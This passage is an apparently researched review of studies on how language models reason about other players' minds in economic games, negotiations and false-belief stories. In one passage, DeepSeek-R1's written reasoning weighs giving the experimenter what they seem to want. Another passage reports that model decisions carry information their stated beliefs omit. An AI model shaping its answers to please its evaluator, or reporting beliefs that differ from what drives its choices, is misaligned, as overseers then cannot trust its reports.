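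The score therefore measures how well a model acts out a personality rather than how closely it resembles people. For example, a fair responder who accepts $4 out of $10, as most people would, scores as $1 away from the human norm.

According to the abstract, reasoning about the other player's mind improves alignment with these norms, but the evidence is thin. Proposers who had to describe the other player's state of mind made opening offers about 16 cents closer to the norm than those who had to think step by step. Proposers with no reasoning instruction were also closer than the step-by-step group, by 14 cents, so describing the other player's state of mind brought offers only about 2 cents closer to the norm than giving no instruction.

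The main analysis also treated the games as independent. Ten games with the same model, personalities and instructions tend to turn out alike, so they provide less information than ten unrelated games. When the researchers refitted the data with a mixed-effects model, which accounts for this similarity, seven of the eight significant effects of the reasoning instructions were no longer significant. The small improvement from describing the other player's mind remained, with weaker evidence than before. The effects of personality held up much better. Greedy and selfless proposers made opening offers about 60 cents further from their norms than fair proposers did.

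In October 2026, Yadav and colleagues corrected a separate analysis. The original paper had reported that greedy proposers came closer to their norm when they abandoned greedy strategies. The analysis code had compared actual choices with combinations that never occurred, such as a greedy player describing its opening offer as generous. In the corrected results, players nearly always did better when they followed their assigned personality. They usually did so. For example, greedy players chose a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 openings.

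### Results for newer models

The revised paper also includes a smaller test, with ten games per condition, of two newer OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 nano), Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these three studies covers the stronger models that developers have released since.

Greedy proposers from all four models met the norm in their opening offers, asking for at least 70%, according to the tables in Yadav and colleagues' paper. The paper nonetheless describes some of the newer models as failing to be greedy, for instance because Opus 4.8 proposed an even split when a greedy proposer faced a fair or greedy responder. Opus 4.8 seems to have played greedily and raised its offers because its partner kept refusing. It reached the even split only at the end, almost always in the fifth round. The offers that its responders refused averaged about $2.50, so it was probably raising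 them step by step, much as the simulated threshold proposer did. When a selfless responder accepted its first offer, it kept about 90%.

Some refusals in these games make sense only to someone who has read the prompt. With no reasoning instruction, a selfless Opus 4.8 responder facing a selfless proposer refused the entire $10 four times before accepting it in the last round. The responder was acting on an instruction to give everything to others, but an observer who didn't know this might suspect confusion or an elaborate strategy.

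Confusion is more plausible for GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the four models. When its selfless proposer faced its greedy responder without being told to reason, they reached a deal in three of ten games. In those three, the selfless proposer kept all the money and the greedy responder agreed to take nothing. The players probably mixed up their shares.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

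DeepSeek-R1 writes out a long train of thought before it answers. Polachek and colleagues reproduce two examples, both with a pie of 20 rupees. In one, the train of thought mentions studies in which people refused low offers and includes the claim that offers below 20% often fail. It raises 4 rupees as an option, then describes 5 as safer, and the model offers 5. This reads as though an acceptance belief guided the choice.

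In the other example, the model switches between offers of 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees before also settling on 5. Much of its reasoning is about the user. It notes that the instructions push towards 1 rupee and considers whether the user wants the game-theory solution or a convincing imitation of a human. Its offer depends partly on a belief about the experimenter, which the standard analysis of the game leaves out. If a model chooses a number to satisfy the experimenter, we can infer little from the number about what the model expects from the responder.

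Both examples are atypical because they end with an offer of 25%, while DeepSeek-R1 offered about 6% on average at this pie size. Polachek and colleagues print no example of the reasoning behind the model's usual offer of 1 rupee.

Yadav and colleagues checked written reasoning more systematically. Three of them read 162 samples and judged whether the reasoning fitted the player's move and its assigned personality. They agreed with each other fairly well about the fit with the move but poorly about the fit with the personality. Some responders' explanations for accepting an offer covered only the proposer's thinking and left out the responder's own preferences. GPT-4o judged the same samples and tended to approve incoherent reasoning as long as the final move was valid.

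Players were instructed to base their decision on the reasoning they had just written, so their moves should match it. Even a perfect match would suggest only that the text influenced the move. It wouldn't show that the text describes a belief the model would have acted on without writing the reasoning first.

A stricter approach is to ask for the belief and the decision separately. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a fresh session, to choose what to do about the same patient. This allows two tests that don't require knowing the model's preferences. If the estimate contains all the model's information relevant to the decision, the decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill once the estimate is known. The model's choices should also shift in a consistent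 direction as its estimates rise.

Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions contained information missing from their reported beliefs, though the gap was small for the strongest models. The same method would suit the Ultimatum Game. Suppose a model reports the same 60% chance of accepting $3 for two responders, but in separate sessions it offers more to the one who would have refused. Its offers would then reflect something about the responders that its stated beliefs left out. A similar gap between beliefs and moves appears in other games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models chose better when the prompt spelled out their own internal belief about the opponent.

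Researchers can also change the model's internal activity directly rather than through text. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 (8B) play the dictator game with a generous personality and with a selfish one, and isolated the pattern of activity that distinguished the two. They then strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model played other games with no assigned personality.

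Strengthening the pattern raised the model's ultimatum offers, and weakening it lowered them. A dictator needs no belief about acceptance, so part of what drives this model's ultimatum offers is probably closer to a want than a belief. The model's minimum acceptable offer moved in the same direction as its offers. A more generous responder should be willing to accept less, so the pattern seems to represent a concern for equal shares more than generosity. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the pattern had almost no effect on the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it didn't simply push all numbers up or down.

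### Playing from memory

The Ultimatum Game is one of the most famous experiments in economics, and language models' training data include a great deal of writing about it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models refused unfair offers more often after a prompt induced sadness or disgust, as people do. It suggests that this may be because the training data describe the human results.

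Araujo and Uhlig concluded from the models' rationales that the models were copying the experimental literature little, if at all. But a model could draw on a study without mentioning it, especially in a short rationale. DeepSeek-R1's longer reasoning does refer to studies and to the Ultimatum Game by name.

A person who had read that responders often refuse offers of less than 20% could reasonably base her acceptance belief on it, so knowledge from books is not a problem in itself. The test is whether the player adapts when the situation changes or keeps giving the usual answer.

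In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested this by changing the payoffs. In one version, the players split 100 points, and a responder who refused an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants as many points as possible should then refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it, while in the ordinary game she should accept every positive offer. Models that play against copies of themselves may never see a low offer, so he gave each model a fixed series of nine offers from 10 to 50 points, with twenty games at each offer.

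Only one of the twelve models he ran set its threshold where the payoffs required, and it was also the only one with special training in reasoning. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Three never developed a threshold. One developed a threshold only when the payoffs changed, but set it where people usually do in the ordinary game, as one would expect from a model that recalled the human result without working out the new incentive.

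Familiarity doesn't explain why three of the models had no threshold, though, because a model that reproduced the human results would refuse low offers and accept high ones. All twelve models Bin Tareaf tested were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones may adapt better.

These responders' mistakes are about the payoffs, not the other player's mind. The same change of rules could test a proposer's beliefs. If the responder gets 40 points for refusing, an offer of 30 is almost certain to fail, though it might well succeed in the ordinary game. A proposer that worked out the responder's position would offer more than 40, while one that relied on the usual human figures might offer exactly 40, which gives the responder no reason to accept.

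## Language models tested on predicting and outguessing other players

A model's offer in the Ultimatum Game depends on both its preferences and its prediction of the responder's reaction, so the offer alone doesn't show what the model predicted. Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by using games in which the players simply compete for points. A model that keeps losing such a game has probably predicted its opponent's moves poorly or failed to act on its predictions.

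In player tests of this kind, the model usually competes against a program whose strategy the researchers know. In observer tests, it watches other players and then predicts their moves or infers what they want.

### Working, shirking and inspecting

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran two player tests with 251 people and 2,099 model agents. Each agent was a separate run of GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek's chat model.

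The first test was the inspection game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses at the same time whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking if the employer doesn't. Either way, the better choice earns the employee 50 more points when people play and 50 more cents when models play.

The people and models all played the employee for 150 rounds. The people thought the employer was a real person, but it was a program. It tracked how often the employee worked and used second-order beliefs, meaning it accounted for how its own past choices would affect the employee's expectations. The program also included some randomness. An employee who always shirked would soon face frequent inspections.

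Under the ordinary prompt, a model received the rules, the payoffs and the results of the last ten rounds, then made a choice. Under a second prompt, it predicted the employer's choice before making its own. This technique, called social chain-of-thought, comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023). In that paper, GPT-4 played a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. When it had to predict the other player's move first, it began taking turns with its partner in round 6. Sohail and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the ordinary prompt because it already reasons before answering.

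| Player | Average payoff with the ordinary prompt | Average payoff when predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27.2 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 and the GPT-4.1 agents that predicted first did about as well as people. The others earned significantly less.

Every model got a higher payoff when it predicted the employer's choice before making its own, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. Payoffs for these two models probably rose because their own choices became less predictable. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds and almost never changed its choice, so the employer could easily exploit it. When it predicted first, it worked in 40% of rounds and changed its choice in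 39%.

The reported averages suggest that a wrong choice earned nothing. If so, an employee who flipped a coin every round would average 25 points, whatever the employer did. DeepSeek matched this average with predictions that were no better than guesses, and Gemini scored below it. People earned only about 2 points more than the coin-flip average.

### Fitting models to the choices

Sohail and colleagues also tried to work out how the players were choosing. They described four possible strategies mathematically and tested which best predicted each group's choices.

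| Strategy | What the employee keeps track of |
|---|---|
| Fixed rate | Nothing, so the chance of working is the same in every round |
| Reward learning | How well each action has paid |
| Fictitious play | How often the employer has inspected |
| Influence play | How often the employer has inspected, and how the employee's own choices change what the employer expects |

In fictitious play, the employee has a first-order belief P, the probability that the employer won't inspect. After each round it becomes

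new P = P + η × (N − P)

where N is 1 if the employer didn't inspect and 0 if he did, and η is the speed of learning. Suppose P is 0.5 and η is 0.3. If the employer doesn't inspect, P rises to 0.65. The expected advantage of working is 50 − 100P, or −15, so the employee will probably shirk next.

Influence play adds a second-order belief:

new P = P + η × (N − P) + κ × (W − Q)

Here W is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if she shirked, Q is her estimate of how likely the employer thought she was to work, and κ is the weight she gives to her own influence. When P is 0.5, Sohail and colleagues' formula gives a Q of 0.2. If κ is 0.1 and she worked, the extra term adds 0.08, so P rises to 0.73 instead of 0.65. She reasons that the employer will now expect more work from her and be less likely to inspect.

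A responder in the repeated Ultimatum Game reasons similarly when she refuses an offer in the hope of a better one later. In both games, a player gives up something now to change what the other player does next.

The researchers fitted η, κ and noise to each group's choices, then estimated how well each strategy would predict choices left out of the fitting. Influence play best described people and GPT-5. With the ordinary prompt, reward learning was best for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, while no learning strategy did better than a fixed rate for Gemini. When the models predicted first, influence play was best for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and fictitious play was best for DeepSeek.

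Even the best of the four descriptions could fit poorly, so the researchers simulated players that followed each winning strategy. The reward-learning simulation of DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt worked in 66% of rounds, while the real one worked in 1.4%. Reward learning clearly doesn't explain its behavior. Influence play did much better for people and for the version of GPT-4.1 that predicted first, reproducing how often they worked, how often they changed their choice and how much they earned. For GPT-5, it got the work and earnings right but predicted changes in 43% of rounds, compared with the actual 53%.

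Strategies based on tracking the opponent unsurprisingly fit better when the prompt tells a model to predict the opponent. A good fit also does not mean that a player's beliefs are accurate. Influence play best described Gemini's choices when it predicted before choosing, but most of those predictions were wrong.

People with a higher κ changed their choice more often and earned more, as the theory predicts, and these individual differences gave the researchers further evidence for it. The same check was not informative for language models, because repeated runs of a model such as GPT-4.1 with the same prompt vary much less than people do.

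### Opponents with different depths of reasoning

The second test was rock-paper-scissors against three programs with different levels of reasoning. Sohail and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z to keep the models from relying on habits learned from text about the game. A win scored 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

A level-0 program has no model of the other player and tends to repeat its frequent moves. A level-1 program predicts that its opponent will do this and picks the move that would win. A level-2 program predicts that its opponent will play like a level-1 program. These levels are numbered one higher than the equivalent depths used earlier for the simulated Ultimatum Game.

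To beat each program, a player should reason exactly one level above it:

| Program | Recent pattern | What the program plays | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | It has often played rock | Rock, out of habit | Paper |
| Level 1 | You have often played rock | Paper, to beat your rock | Scissors |
| Level 2 | It has often played rock | Scissors, to beat the paper it expects from you | Rock |

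More depth isn't always better. A player who gives the third reply to the first program will only tie.

People played 40 rounds against each of the three programs, while each model agent played against only one program. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. Its score rose by about 0.06 points per round with each level of opponent sophistication, while people's scores fell by about 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Prompting DeepSeek to predict first halved its decline but didn't raise its overall score, though the same prompt had helped much more in the inspection game.

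Sohail and colleagues then used the CHASE model to estimate what each player believed about the opponent's level in every round. CHASE was developed for the experiment on adaptive reasoning in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*. According to these estimates, GPT-5 usually reasoned one level above its opponent, whichever program it faced. People and DeepSeek did so reliably only against the level-0 program.

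These results cover only about 55% of the rounds, because CHASE found no dominant belief in the rest. Within each group, players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher. The evidence that GPT-5 scored higher is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so by tracking its opponents' depth.

The conditions also favoured the models, which had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people relied on memory and had to choose within three seconds. GPT-5 outplayed people under these conditions, but this doesn't show how they would compare if people could take notes.

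Other models have been easier to exploit. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that after a loss in rock-paper-scissors, many models made the same type of switch, often more than 60% of the time, which an opponent who noticed could use to win. People varied their responses more.

### Separating belief from choice

A player may score low because it expected the wrong move, worked out the wrong reply to the move it expected, or worked out the right reply but chose something else. The score alone doesn't show which step went wrong. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tried to separate the steps by first telling a model what to believe about its opponent.

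They tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on three games. One was the number-guessing game that Barak and Costa-Gomes used with students. In another, the 11–20 game, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more.

If you expect the other player to request 20, your best request is 19, which earns you 39. If you expect 19, your best request is 18, and so on down to 11. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best reply to it is 20, and the cycle starts again. The researchers told a model how many of these steps its opponent would take and checked whether the model took one more.

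The third game was a table of payoffs with six options for each player and no background story. The researchers invented it so that models couldn't rely on having read about it.

Most models could find the best reply even when their opponent reasoned through many steps, and those trained for reasoning did better. Many mistakes in the number-guessing game were arithmetic errors, and accepting answers within 10% of the correct number instead of 5% often raised scores substantially. Models that can work out the best reply to a given belief about their opponent should also be able to choose a sensible offer if told how likely each offer is to be accepted. A test could supply those probabilities and compare the models' offers with the ones that earn the most on average.

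When the researchers let the models form their own expectations about people, most stopped after three or four steps of reasoning, although they could go much further. Some went further in their written reasoning but then settled on fewer steps because people wouldn't think that far ahead. In a smaller follow-up, when the opponent was described as a human, the most common depth ranged from two to four steps, depending on the model, but when it was described as a copy of the model, every model went straight to the equilibrium, the answer that endless reasoning would reach.

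Such expectations can be wrong, as they were for the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment who overestimated the models. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested whether the models' choices followed from their beliefs, but not whether those beliefs matched how real opponents play.

The models also varied their requests too little in the 11–20 game. In equilibrium, players should vary them randomly, mostly to avoid being predictable, but the models repeatedly chose one request or a small set of them. Making their output more random hardly changed this. Many favoured 11, 19 or 20, which are at or near the ends of the range. A player in the Ultimatum Game may also have a good reason to vary her choices, but in a single game the best offer or reply seldom requires it.

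### Beliefs inside the model

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* examines the same steps inside three models: Llama 3.1 (70B), Qwen3 (32B) and gpt-oss (20B). The models played repeated two-choice games, a 20-card form of poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player tries to hide that they don't know a secret word.

The researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it chose a move. They then trained a simple program, called a probe, to infer hidden facts from this activity, such as an opponent's card. They also asked the model about these facts directly. The probe's answers were more accurate than the model's in four of the five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the model's activity.

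The researchers call what the probe finds an internal belief. But a probe may detect information the model has taken in but isn't using. For example, the opponent's past moves are in the prompt, so the model's activity could contain a record of them even if the model hasn't predicted what the opponent will do.

To test whether the beliefs affect choices, the researchers pushed the model's activity towards a different belief and checked whether its moves changed accordingly. The internal beliefs had some influence, but not much. In the repeated games, the moves shifted in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance.

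Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' choices more but didn't reliably earn them more points, partly because the models favored whichever action came first in the prompt. They often gave the best reply to their own internal belief a probability above 90% when it came first, but a lower and much less consistent probability when it came second.

The models also had difficulty combining inferences. In one set of games, the model had to infer which of two types its opponent was. When the prompt described how often each type chose each action, the probes for the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. When each type also behaved differently in two kinds of round, accuracy fell below 65%. When the model had to work out each type's behaviour from its payoffs, accuracy was sometimes close to chance.

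An onlooker in the Ultimatum Game has to combine inferences in a similar way. To predict whether a responder will accept 2 coins, the onlooker may need to work out how large the responder thinks the pie is, how far behind the proposer that would leave her, and how much she minds being behind.

The models also updated their beliefs less accurately as a game went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another plays it 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type. Early in the repeated games, changes in the models' internal beliefs followed such updates fairly well. By round 10, the correlation between the two had dropped to less than half its starting value, and the models reacted too weakly to new evidence. A responder with this problem might be slow to notice that a generous proposer had started cutting its offers.

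### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested newer models with a game that lets researchers check both choices and beliefs. A hider and a seeker each pick one of two places. The seeker wins a point if they pick the same place, and the hider wins a point if they don't. The model plays 50 rounds against a program that learns from the model's choices. The program stores its beliefs as probabilities, so the researchers know exactly what it predicts and how likely it is to make each move.

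GPT-5.4 scored 9 points more per match as hider against one of the more sophisticated programs when it was asked to identify its opponent's strategy and predict the next move before choosing. As seeker, it gained an estimated 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Qwen3.6 showed no clear gain in either role. An older model, Qwen2.5 (32B), did far worse with these added steps against a simple opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones.

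Bigger models weren't consistently better players either. Against the same sophisticated program, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost about 5 points per match as seeker, and the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.

In the study's observer test, GPT-5.4 read records of earlier games and estimated what the program believed about its opponent's next move. Its estimates were less accurate than answering 50% every time. Asking GPT-5.4 for this second-order belief before asking it to predict the program's own move didn't clearly improve the prediction.

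GPT-5.4 picked the best action in 52 of 54 decisions when Xie and colleagues gave it the program's true beliefs, compared with 36 when it relied on its own estimates. It also predicted almost perfectly when given the program's exact rules. The model could therefore calculate from rules and use a correct belief, but had trouble inferring that belief from the moves alone. The 54 decisions came from only six games, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

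Xie and colleagues supplied correct beliefs, whereas the prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* contained the model's own beliefs, which could be wrong. This difference may explain why written beliefs helped only a little in that study. When Xie and colleagues supplied beliefs from the wrong rounds, GPT-5.4 made much worse decisions.

Xie and colleagues also show how a model can play better without forming accurate beliefs. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5 (7B) on examples of good moves. One learned only which move to make, and its average score as seeker rose from −13.5 to 2.3 against a program used in training. The other also learned to identify the opponent's strategy and predict its next move before choosing. This version also played better in both roles, but its reports of the program's beliefs were less accurate than giving the same guess every time. In a game with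 two choices, a player needs only to know which move is more likely, so a seeker will look in the same place whether it puts the chance that the hider is there at 51% or 95%.

A proposer in the Ultimatum Game needs more precise estimates than a player of hide-and-seek. In the earlier example, his best offer fell from 5 to 4 when he believed an offer of 4 had a 90% chance of being accepted instead of 80%. A model could do well at hide-and-seek with beliefs too rough to choose between these offers.

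### Taking the larger share

The Centipede Game is closer to bargaining because the players take turns and divide a sum of money. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a version with up to six turns. On each turn, a player can either take 75% of the money and end the game, leaving the other player 25%, or pass the decision to the other player.

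At most of the points where they could take the money, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5 (9B) and Gemma 4 (31B) almost always did. This fits a selfish player who expects the other to be selfish too, but it doesn't show that the models formed that expectation. They might have taken the larger share whatever the other player would do, or reproduced the textbook solution. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes that earlier research has often found that more capable models make less varied choices.

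Taking the money in the Centipede Game resembles offering 25% to a player who has no power to refuse. In the Ultimatum Game, the same offer would be risky because a human responder might reject it. A model's behaviour in the Centipede Game therefore gives little indication of whether it would foresee a refusal.

### Predicting people's moves and motives

In an observer test, researchers can ask a model directly about players' motives, which a player test leaves out. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models predict players' actions in the Social Prediction Game. The players had motives such as greed or a dislike of risk, which an observer could learn by watching them over several rounds.

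The best models predicted almost as accurately as people, but the models' accuracy didn't improve as they saw more rounds. People used what they learned about a player's motives. A model that starts with good general expectations could match people's average accuracy without learning anything about the particular player.

The researchers then moved the same players to the inspection game. People could apply what they had learned about a player to the new game, but the models couldn't. This is harder than predicting another move in a familiar game, because the observer can't just assume that the player will repeat an earlier action, but has to identify a motive and work out what it implies under different rules.

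An observer of the Ultimatum Game could face the same task. If she has seen a player take every chance to gain at someone else's expense, she might expect him to make a low offer. But he may also fear a refusal, so she could be right about his greed and still predict the wrong offer.

Models in the other experiments could reason through many steps when the researchers told them how an opponent thinks, so Shrestha and colleagues' suggestion that their models may lack reasoning capabilities is too broad for their results. The models seem instead to have trouble learning about a particular player from experience, much as GPT-5.4 struggled to infer beliefs from records of hide-and-seek.

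### Inferring preferences from a series of offers

Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, tested whether models can infer a negotiator's preferences from her offers. Each offer covers several issues at once, such as the destination and type of accommodation for a holiday.

A deal's value to a negotiator is the sum, over all issues, of each issue's importance multiplied by how much she likes the option chosen. Suppose the destination has a weight of 0.7 and accommodation 0.3. If she values Paris at 1, Berlin at 0.4, a hotel at 1 and a hostel at 0.5, then a hostel in Paris is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 to her, and a hotel in Berlin is worth 0.58. She will probably give up the hotel before Paris, so an observer who sees her keep asking for Paris can infer that the destination matters more to her.

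Kuru and colleagues ran 60 negotiations between programs designed to make concessions as people do. Each negotiation had a limit of 20 rounds, and 23 ended without a deal. Eight language models then estimated each side's preferences from its offers, which made 120 tasks.

The researchers compared the models with two simple counting methods. The basic one gives an issue more weight each time a negotiator leaves it unchanged between offers, and counts early offers more heavily. The other compares groups of offers to reduce the effect of random changes.

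The table shows averages over the five subjects of negotiation. The first figure measures how well the estimated ranking of all possible deals matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The second measures the typical error in a deal's estimated value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Match with the true ranking | Error in value |
|---|---|---|
| Basic counting | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.21 |
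| Grok 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Grouped counting | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Kuru and colleagues conclude that models generally beat the counting methods in most subjects. On average, however, basic counting ranked deals better than any of the models did. Its lead comes from one negotiation, Island, which had eight issues and the strongest conflict between the players. When Island is excluded, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o rank deals slightly better than basic counting. Several models were also better at estimating how much a deal was worth.

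The prompt helped the models considerably by telling them that early offers show what a negotiator wants, that later ones show concessions, and that the issues on which a negotiator rarely changes position matter more. The counting methods rely on much the same assumptions. The test therefore shows that models can apply these rules to a short series of offers, but not that they would come up with the rules themselves. The negotiators were programs that broadly followed the rules, whereas a person might bluff by holding firm on something she didn't care about.

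Of all these tests, this one is most like the Ultimatum Game, because the observer infers what the negotiators want from their offers and the negotiators can fail to agree. But in the Ultimatum Game, everyone knows that both players would normally like more money, and the hidden information is how small a share a responder would refuse and why. The models in this test also had nothing to gain or lose from the negotiations, and refusing an offer usually led to another one.

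Researchers can also reverse the roles and try to predict what a language model will do. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* describes a method that predicts a model's behaviour from its choices in only five to ten situations. On average, the predictions explained about half of the variation in the model's behaviour in new situations. The study also found that models cooperated with a stranger as much as with a copy of themselves when the stranger was likely to act as they did. When a model is told it is playing against itself, its choices may therefore depend on how similarly it expects the two players to act.

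### When the other player can refuse

Skill at outguessing an opponent may not help a proposer much in a single Ultimatum Game. If he assumes the responder wants only money, he will offer 1 coin however many layers of reasoning he adds. To see why an offer of 4 might earn him more, he has to know that many people would rather get nothing than accept a very small share. In rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, the rules define the opponent's goal, so a model can win without having to work out what the opponent wants.

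Because the responder can refuse, it is also risky for the proposer to learn about her. In rock-paper-scissors, a player sees the opponent's move after every round, whatever she chose. A proposer sees only how the responder answers the offer he made, and if he tests a low offer and she refuses it, both get nothing.

Suppose a proposer plays ten rounds with a responder who has a fixed minimum acceptable offer and will certainly accept 5 out of 10 coins. If he always offers 5, he earns 50 coins. If he tries 3 first and she accepts, he can keep offering 3 and earn 70. If she refuses, he can return to 5 and earn 45. Trying 3 is worthwhile if he thinks it has more than a 20% chance of acceptance. If they played only one round, he would need to think the chance was above 71%.

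A version of this game could test a model the way Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek does. The responder would be a program whose minimum acceptable offer the researchers know. After each round, they could ask the model how likely the program is to accept each offer, then score the model's beliefs and offers separately. A model that kept offering 5 might have a poor idea of the minimum, or it might know that 3 had a reasonable chance of being accepted but be unwilling to risk a refusal.

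## What a pass or a failure on these tests shows

A seller who may be facing a bluffing buyer has good reason to wonder what the buyer thinks she believes, while a responder in a single game with a known pie has little reason to wonder this about the proposer. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides mentalizing into two steps, deciding whether and how deeply to model the other person's mind, and then drawing the right conclusions at that depth. The simulated responder that mistook simple threshold proposers for random ones went wrong at the first step, because it reasoned correctly but at a depth that didn't suit its partner.

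Wagner and colleagues argue that most tests of language models cover only the second step. A question such as "Where does Anna think Ben will look?" already specifies whose beliefs matter and how many layers of belief to consider, so answering it is close to solving a logic puzzle. A model that answers correctly may still ignore other people's beliefs when nobody mentions them, or treat an offer decided by a coin flip as strategic. They recommend tests in which the situation changes as the model acts, like many of the tests psychologists use with people.

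Some later tests leave more of the first step to the model. Sohail and colleagues had models play against programs of unknown depth. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models try to settle independently on the same answer, while varying how much each knew about what the other knew. Only the most advanced models managed this. The others failed mainly because they confused what they knew privately with what both players knew. A proposer who made this mistake would expect the responder to know the size of a pie that only the proposer had seen.

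*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) found that instructions about how deeply to reason did not reliably change how models that process both images and text behaved in a game.

Models also make mistakes when the question does specify the depth. The 2023 test FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss information. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes a rerun on a fifth of the material. Under FANToM's strictest score, a model gets credit for a scenario only if it answers every related question about beliefs correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023, and GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4%, compared with 87.5% for people.

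This score magnifies small weaknesses. A model that answered each of five questions correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 66% of the time. Some of the errors are also debatable. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina as Elena, who had heard about his family's New Year tradition before she left. The official answer is that Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The test counts this as a failure, but the model's answer may be better than the official one.

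### Stories with true and false beliefs

*Doing Things with Words* (2025) adopts two criteria for a valid test of mentalizing. The other person's state of mind must differ from the test-taker's own, and no simpler process should be able to produce the right answer. The story of Maxi's chocolate meets the first criterion. The second is harder to meet with language models, which were probably trained on many versions of the story.

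In 2023, Tomer Ullman altered a standard story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. He made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and models that had handled the usual version got this one wrong. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reply to this criticism, that many such errors come from a poor grasp of the physical situation rather than an inability to represent beliefs. A model that doesn't work out that people can see through a transparent bag will attribute the wrong belief even if it reasons correctly from there.

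Stories in which the character's belief is true help to detect shortcuts. A model that always names the place where the object started scores 100% if every story contains a false belief, but only 50% if half the stories contain a true one.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used a balanced set of this kind, with 16 versions of each of 12 stories, or 192 in all. The versions differ in whether the character sees the object move, which place the story mentions first, and whether the last sentence describes what the character thinks or does. The researchers measured which place each of 41 openly available models assigned a higher probability as the next word, rather than asking the models for an answer.

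In 14 of the models, or 34%, these probabilities depended significantly on whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. The largest models had about 32 billion parameters, and the sample left out the leading commercial models. The 34% is therefore weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now, especially when they can reason before answering.

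Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, ran 17 models on the same 192 versions. Larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when it was true. A researcher who used only false-belief stories would have seen only the improvement.

The word "thinks" explains part of this pattern. We usually say John *knows* the book is in the basket if it is there, and *thinks* it is if we are unsure or believe he is wrong. When the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the…", models tended to choose the book's previous location, which raised their scores on false beliefs and lowered them on true ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also isolated a pattern of internal activity linked to the word and showed that it drove the models' answers.

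They don't conclude that the models lack mentalizing, since a learned association can interfere with real reasoning about beliefs. For example, Trott and colleagues found that the word "thinks" biased people's answers too, by about as much as it biased the typical model's. People also got about one version in six wrong, which doesn't show that adults can't understand false beliefs. A model's failure on an oddly worded story is therefore weak evidence that it lacks mentalizing, unless people reliably pass the same version.

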